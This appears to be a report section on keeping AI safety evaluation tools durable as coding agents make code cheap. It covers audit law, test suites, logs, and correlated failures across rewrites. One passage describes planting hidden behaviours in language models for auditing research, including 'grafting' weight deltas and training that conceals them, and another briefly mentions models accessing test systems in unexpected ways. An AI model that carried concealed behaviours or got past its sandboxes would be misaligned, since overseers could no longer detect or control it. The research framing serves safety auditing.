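Outside reliance on safety results is becoming more formal in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The rule covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations. Otherwise similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

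The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer has to provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

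None of these provisions sets a standard for evaluation software. A developer doesn't have to use a shared harness, publish its code or show that its scores are valid. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every promised evaluation without finding out whether the harness missed half the failures. A more demanding auditor might treat changes to the harness as part of internal controls and ask who approved them, but the law doesn't explicitly require this.

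The ban on misleading statements might indirectly push developers to check their tools. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published a falsely reassuring score would presumably argue that it had reasonably trusted its harness. That argument seems weaker if an agent wrote the harness and nobody at the company had read it, though it is uncertain how a court would treat it.

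Annual audits also make disposable tools less attractive. If a private harness has 20,000 lines of code and an auditor reads 200 lines an hour, reading it takes 100 hours. If the company replaces the harness every year, the auditor has to start again. An auditor who already knows Inspect can concentrate on the company's settings, extensions and logs. A coding agent could do some of the reading, but the auditor would need a reason to trust the agent.

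Records may also outlast the tools. The developer has to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, but the audit provisions don't require it to keep the harness working. An investigator who wants to repeat an evaluation years later may find a detailed report and no way to run the test.

Federal arrangements are voluntary and less detailed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now listed under SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers of oversight. Controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports.

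The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the reported terms covers the quality of evaluation tools.

One commitment comes close. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Several of the known incidents began in test environments, so an auditor who took this seriously would have to inspect sandboxes. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually cover harnesses too.

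### Who answers for code nobody has read

Auditors and users both need someone who can explain a tool. zihaoliu observes that when an agent writes the code, its human "author" often acts more like a reviewer and understands the edge cases only superficially. This may not matter when a user reports a crash, because the author can pass the report to an agent and check that the crash is gone. It matters much more when a user asks whether a score is right. An agent can explain what the code does, but it may have to guess why the code does it, and the author can't tell whether the guess is correct.

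Small omissions can also make a tool hard for others to use. zihaoliu gives the example of an agent that installs the latest version of each library without recording which versions it used. Months later, another researcher installs newer versions with different defaults and gets a different result from the same experiment. The original author may not know where to look for the cause.

Li and colleagues, whose field report covers scientific software, worry that if tools become easy to rewrite, the users of an existing tool could be divided between superficially similar ones. The people willing to check code would be divided too, so a field could end up with several rewrites, none of them tested well enough to use, even though the same effort would have been enough to test one version.

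Their contributors mostly avoided this by working with maintainers or finding new ones. The MHCflurry team released its port within the original project, and the contributor to cyvcf2 prepared changes for the existing maintainers to review. An agent-assisted Rust rewrite of FastQC, a tool for checking the quality of DNA data, ran three times as fast as the original. The contributors then brought the same speedup to the original Java program, so its users could benefit without switching. STAR no longer had an active maintainer, so the contributors gave their version to a consortium rather than let its future depend on one person.

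Li and colleagues advise talking to the maintainers well before a rewrite is ready and agreeing on who will handle bug reports, licensing and compatibility with older versions. Their sample consists of finished projects, so it probably overstates how welcoming maintainers are. A maintainer who receives 10,000 lines of agent-written code has to understand it before taking responsibility for it, and may reasonably refuse.

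Agents can also help maintainers keep the old tool going, which would remove one reason to replace it. NumPy, a basic library for scientific computing in Python, merged 326 changes labelled as maintenance in 2025. Li and colleagues assume that agents would save two hours of coding on each, and calculate that this would give the maintainers about 650 more hours a year for work such as reviewing code and deciding what to keep compatible. Most shared safety tools are also short of maintainers' time.

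### When several rewrites agree

People can sometimes come to trust a new tool without waiting years if earlier users have published their tests and logs. A team can then run a new scorer on hundreds of old projects in a weekend. In the example of a fault that affects one project in 100, logs from 300 projects would give the team the same 95% chance of encountering the fault that the original users took years to reach. Outsiders can check the result by repeating the runs themselves.

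This works well for a port. After a redesign, though, the old logs contain few examples of whatever made the redesign necessary, so that part of the new tool's record has to come from use. Public logs still help, because each group can learn from the others' runs.

Another shortcut is to have several groups or agents write the tool separately and see whether the versions agree. Disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one version is wrong or the specification is unclear. Agreement is harder to interpret, because people working separately can fail on the same difficult cases. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without conferring. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. On 1,255 of them, two or more programs failed, far more than one would expect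 if the failures had been independent.

Versions written by one model are likely to have more in common than that. Suppose each of $k$ versions has a probability $e$ of mishandling a case that the specification leaves open. With probability $\beta$ they all make the same choice for a shared reason, and otherwise they choose independently. If there is only one way to be wrong, the chance that all of them agree on the wrong answer is

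$$\beta e + (1-\beta)e^k$$

With $e$ at 20%, three independent versions would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. If they share their reasoning half the time, the figure rises to 10.4%. Using ten versions instead of three would lower it only to 10%, because extra versions don't reduce the first term, which is the chance that the versions share their reasoning and it is wrong. If the model always makes the same choice, any number of versions is no better than one.

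Nobody seems to have measured $\beta$ for safety tools written by coding agents. Using models from different companies should lower it, though those models are trained on much of the same public code. Having different people write the specifications probably helps more, since versions built from one specification all inherit its mistakes. In the case of the harness that passed unfinished runs, three teams working from a description of the danger might have handled those runs in three different ways. Their scores would then have disagreed on the runs that somebody needed to read.

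## Which parts of a tool are still worth making durable

A team that replaces a safety tool doesn't have to replace all of it. Besides its code, a tool has an interface (the commands and names that users write into their own programs) and usually a specification and a test suite. Its owners also collect reference outputs, logs of past runs and sometimes models with planted behaviours. Agents make some of these parts much easier to recreate than others, and a paradigm shift that makes one part obsolete may leave the rest usable.

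| Part | Work to recreate it with agents | What ruins it | Worth extra investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Little, if the interface and tests survive | Almost any change in models or their APIs | Rarely |
| Interface | Little for its authors, more for its users | A change in what there is to record or score | Yes, if several projects use it |
| Specification | Quick to draft, slow to decide | A change in what counts as a right answer | Yes, especially the reasons behind it |
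| Test suite | Little if an old tool can supply the answers, a lot if people must | A redesign, for tests that only copy old behaviour | Yes, for cases that people have judged |
| Reference outputs | Almost none while the old tool and models still run, impossible afterwards | A redesign | Only enough to save them in time |
| Models with planted behaviours | Some computing time and a lot of checking | A new generation of models | More in the training data than in the models |
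| Stored logs | A full rerun, if the models still exist | A new way of using models | Yes |
| Data format | Little, if the old files contain everything | New kinds of data, such as agents' tool calls | No, use a shared one |

### Disposable code behind a lasting interface

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes people using coding agents to automate devices in their homes. The devices' interfaces are undocumented and can change without warning, so automating them used to take a lot of work up front and frustrating, repeated repairs afterwards. Willison argues that because code now takes so little effort to produce, the prospect of maintaining it or starting again "carries way less psychological baggage".

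Much safety tooling is in a similar position, because it depends on model APIs and architectures that its authors don't control. But its failures can be harder to notice. If a home automation script fails, the lights stay off, whereas a faulty harness can keep producing believable scores.

A larger example comes from the internet company Cloudflare, where one engineering manager used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in under a week and for about $1,100 in model fees. The new version, vinext, covered 94% of Next.js's interface, though it was still experimental. Several companies, including Cloudflare, had tried this before. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner gives four reasons it worked this time: Next.js had thorough documentation, it had a large test suite, an existing build tool called Vite handled the hardest parts, and the models had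 become good enough. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing.

Other people had already made three of the four. Cloudflare could treat the code as disposable because the interface, the tests and the library underneath it were durable.

TransformerLens made a similar tradeoff in version 3, when it replaced its hand-written models with adapters. In the migration guide's example, the user changes only the import, the line that loads the model and one optional setting. The interface was worth keeping because many people had written code that used it. If 200 analyses call an interface and each takes an hour to update and recheck, users will spend 200 hours switching to a new one, however quickly an agent wrote it.

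An interface can still become obsolete. Commands that return attention patterns, for example, are useless on recurrent layers, which have none. Larson describes version 3's support for hybrid and recurrent models as rough and in need of more work. Commands that return the activations passing between layers should last longer.

### Tests as the valuable part

In *The 2nd Phase of Agentic Development*, Breunig (2026) considers writing the tests by far the hardest part of starting a project in which agents work from a specification. Breunig says this is why many developers borrow an existing test suite or generate tests from a program they trust.

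In January Breunig published whenwords, a library that turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". Willison (2026) explains that it contains no code. Users give their agent the specification, a file of tests, and the name of a programming language, and the agent writes the library. This works well for a small job whose right answers nobody disputes. A specification for an evaluation harness would also have to settle how to handle cases such as unfinished runs, and making those decisions takes longer than writing them down.

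The developers of the database engine SQLite have treated its tests as an asset for much longer. The library has about 156,000 lines of code, and the developers count 590 times as many lines of test code and scripts. Some of the tests are public, but others are proprietary, including TH3, a suite that exercises every branch of the core code in both directions. According to SQLite's history of TH3, the developers spent ten months of intense effort bringing it to its coverage target.

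Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, once hoped to sell its tests, but nobody bought them. In an interview quoted in Changelog's *How SQLite is tested*, Hipp says they became "our business value, our intellectual property", since anyone can copy the code but not the full test suite. Hipp calls this only a little bit of advantage, and coding agents may have reduced it further, because an agent can run SQLite on inputs it writes itself and record the answers.

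Two of SQLite's practices would suit safety tools. Its TH3 tests use only the published interface, so they would still run if somebody rewrote all the code behind it. The developers also don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added a test that would have exposed it. For a harness, that would mean saving every transcript it scored wrongly, with the right verdict.

In February 2026, an issue on the public site of tldraw, which makes a drawing library and charges for using it in production, jokingly proposed moving the company's tests to a private repository. The proposal was believable enough that Willison (2026), an expert, reported it as a real plan, apparently prompted by Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js, and later added a correction. Another issue, which proposed translating the source code into Traditional Chinese to confuse AI agents, was also a joke. The maintainer explained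 that moving the tests would slow development down, and that the company's value lay in making good product decisions.

Even an excellent test suite may be little help after a redesign. In *Link*, Pike (2026) passes on a warning from Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of Forestwalk, that tests "verify that code does what it did before". Such tests can pass even when the code does the wrong thing.

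Test cases that people have judged are more likely to stay useful after a paradigm shift. Suppose someone has read a transcript, decided that the model leaked customer data and written a sentence explaining why. That verdict doesn't depend on any harness, so developers can still use it to test a redesigned scorer. Agents can generate more such cases, but somebody has to check them. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a review of how developers build tests for robots and other physical agents, finds that automation rarely removes effort and more often moves it elsewhere. For generated tests, the effort moves to validation, because a test can look plausible without being valid.

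Breunig thinks developers are moving from copying old software to rethinking it. One example is Pretext, a library for laying out text on web pages. Its design was new, but real browsers still provided the correct measurements, and its author had agents compare Pretext's measurements with them for weeks. A team redesigning a safety tool would usually have to rely on judged cases and models with planted behaviors instead.

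### Logs that outlast their scores

Full logs are still worth keeping because an agent can rewrite a scorer in minutes but can't rerun a model that a company has withdrawn. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to apply a new scorer to an old Inspect log without running the model again, and how to keep the new scores beside the old ones. In the earlier example of a harness that marked every unfinished run as passed, a team could correct its past results in an afternoon if it had kept full logs, but would have to repeat the runs if it had kept only the scores.

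Repeating evaluation runs can be expensive. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected evaluation results for 22,235 models in a shared database. They conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent evaluations, reasoning models and repeated runs.

Raw measurements stay useful for longer than finished scores. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a common formula is

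$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L/N}$$

where $L$ is the model's total prediction loss and $N$ is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues found that for Llama-2-7B one program counted $N$ in tokens and reported 5.47, while another counted it in words and reported 8.79. The loss was the same in both cases. Someone who had saved only the 8.79 couldn't compare it with the other figure, but someone who had saved $L$ and both counts could compute either.

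Most records contain much less than that. Batzner and colleagues found results in 31 formats. Averaged across these, only 23% of results included the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The choice of format matters even though agents can quickly write converters between formats, because no converter can supply a temperature that nobody recorded. The format that Batzner and colleagues propose has fields for such settings, and new versions can add more for new kinds of data without changing old records.

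Long agent runs produce very large logs, but their size is becoming less of a reason to delete them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that newer versions of Inspect shrink the logs of typical agent benchmarks about tenfold and can also convert old logs.

Agents couldn't recreate some data. METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take skilled people, so an agent can't supply the measurements. Of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Those five timings didn't depend on which harness METR used, so they remained useful after it moved to Inspect. This is a good reason to prefer, as Forethought does, datasets over scaffolding made for one model.

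### Replanting behaviours in newer models

Models with planted behaviours go out of date quickly. A tool that finds a hidden bias in Llama 3.3 may fail on a newer model, and a tool built for a new architecture may not run on Llama at all. Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 AuditBench models along with the training data and the pipeline that generated it. For each behaviour, one training method used 40,000 invented documents describing it, and the other used 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrating it. The team also made a second set of models from the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

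Sometimes researchers can reuse the training as well as the data. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then post-train it to behave as an assistant. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training the finished assistant on the invented documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, instead train the base model on them and add the resulting change in weights, $\Delta$, to the assistant's weights:

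$$\theta_{\text{planted}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta$$

They learn $\Delta$ before any post-training, so they can add it to each later assistant made from the same base model. They call this grafting.

Grafting also does less damage. When Nutter and colleagues planted behaviours in Qwen 3 14B in the usual way, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% for the original model. Grafted behaviours were sometimes weaker, especially in Llama, though later training to conceal them removed most of the difference.

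Nutter and colleagues also planted one AuditBench behaviour in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and a different architecture. The old $\Delta$ fits only the model it came from, so they had to train a new one. The documents are therefore more durable than the $\Delta$.

Someone still has to check each new planted model. Wang and colleagues proposed measures of how realistic such models are, but warn that these are only proxies and that teams could over-optimise for them. A team can reuse the measures, but the results for one model don't show that the next is realistic.

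### Duplicated code and shared libraries

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coding agents reuse existing code. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five programming tasks each, set in five established Python libraries. For each task, a strong model wrote a reference solution that calls functions from the library and, after the first task, functions from earlier in the chain. The agent starts each task in a fresh session, with its own earlier code still in place and a list of the functions it has written. The reuse rate is the share of existing functions called by the reference solution that the agent's solution also calls.

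Ma and colleagues ran four models in two agent programs each, for a total of 3,000 tasks. The agents' reuse of their own earlier functions fell from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth, even though they had opened nearly all the relevant code. The share of task chains containing a function that reimplemented an existing one rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth. The share of tests the agents passed barely changed, so a team that looked only at test results would have missed the duplication.

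An agent can have good reasons not to call the same functions as a reference solution, so a low reuse rate isn't always a fault. The duplication figure is stronger evidence of a fault, because it counts a function only if the agent doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that function relies on. The study covers only five libraries, and its four models don't include the strongest of late 2026.

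The duplication matters more the longer the code will last. It does little harm in a script for one experiment, but a harness that agents extend for two years might contain two copies of the code that determines when a run is over. If someone fixes only one, a model's score will depend on which copy the evaluation uses.

Ma and colleagues also varied what they told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier work. It reused 30.0% of its functions when the instructions didn't mention them, 29.2% when the instructions included the full source code, and 67.8% when they listed each function's name, location and behaviour. The instructions with the list also encouraged reuse, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a short description of the interface seems easy to keep current, and it helps people as well.

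When each group writes its own evaluation harness, groups also duplicate each other's work, and their results can differ. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another. A shared library avoids such gaps and gives agents one place to look for existing functions.

### Spending 100 person-days

Suppose a group has 100 person-days to build an evaluation harness and expects one paradigm shift during its life. It could spend all 100 on a general harness with ordinary tests. Or it could spend 40 on a throwaway harness and 60 on a strong test set of transcripts that people have judged. Assume that both work equally well until the shift, so that the choice depends only on the cost of the next rebuild. Assume too that agents make coding ten times cheaper. The other numbers are also invented:

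| Work after the shift, in person-days | General harness | Throwaway harness and strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Port: coding | 2 (20 by hand) | 10 (100 by hand) |
| Port: checking | 15 | 5 |
| Port: total | 17 | 15 |
| Redesign: design | 15 | 25 |
| Redesign: coding | 4 (40 by hand) | 10 (100 by hand) |
| Redesign: judged test cases | 60 (all new) | 30 (half survive) |
| Redesign: total | 79 | 65 |

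For a port, the two options take nearly the same time, and which is quicker depends on how much coding has sped up. If coding is $s$ times faster, the general harness takes $20/s + 15$ days and the throwaway one takes $100/s + 5$ days, which are equal when $s$ is 8. If $s$ is only 3.2, the earlier estimate for agents that succeed 79% of the time, the general harness takes 21 days and the throwaway one takes 36.

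For a redesign, the choice depends mainly on how many of the judged cases are still usable. If a share $k$ of them are, the throwaway option takes $35 + 60(1-k)$ days, which is less than the general harness's 79 days as long as $k$ is above about 27%. A move from one chat model to another would probably leave far more than that usable, but a move from chat to agents might not. If no cases are usable, the throwaway option takes 95 days, 16 more than the general harness.

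That assumes the general harness's structure fits the new kind of evaluation. If it doesn't, redesigning the harness also takes 95 days, and the test set is the better choice if even a few cases survive. Coding time matters less here than for a port. If half the cases survive, $s$ would have to fall below 3 to reverse the choice.

Counting other users' work can also reverse the result. Suppose each outside team that relies on the harness needs two days to adapt to a replacement, but none if the general harness keeps its interface. The throwaway option then loses its advantage with one such team for a port, or seven for a redesign. The group could avoid much of this adaptation work by putting the new code behind the old interface, as Cloudflare did with Next.js.

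For most groups, using Inspect is better than either of these options, because it is already a general harness and other people maintain it. METR now recommends that new projects consider Inspect, even on the page for its own harness, *Vivaria*. If learning Inspect took ten days, the group would have 90 left for judged cases and for logs that a future scorer could use. Building another general harness makes sense mainly for a group whose evaluations don't fit Inspect and whose work other teams will want to build on.
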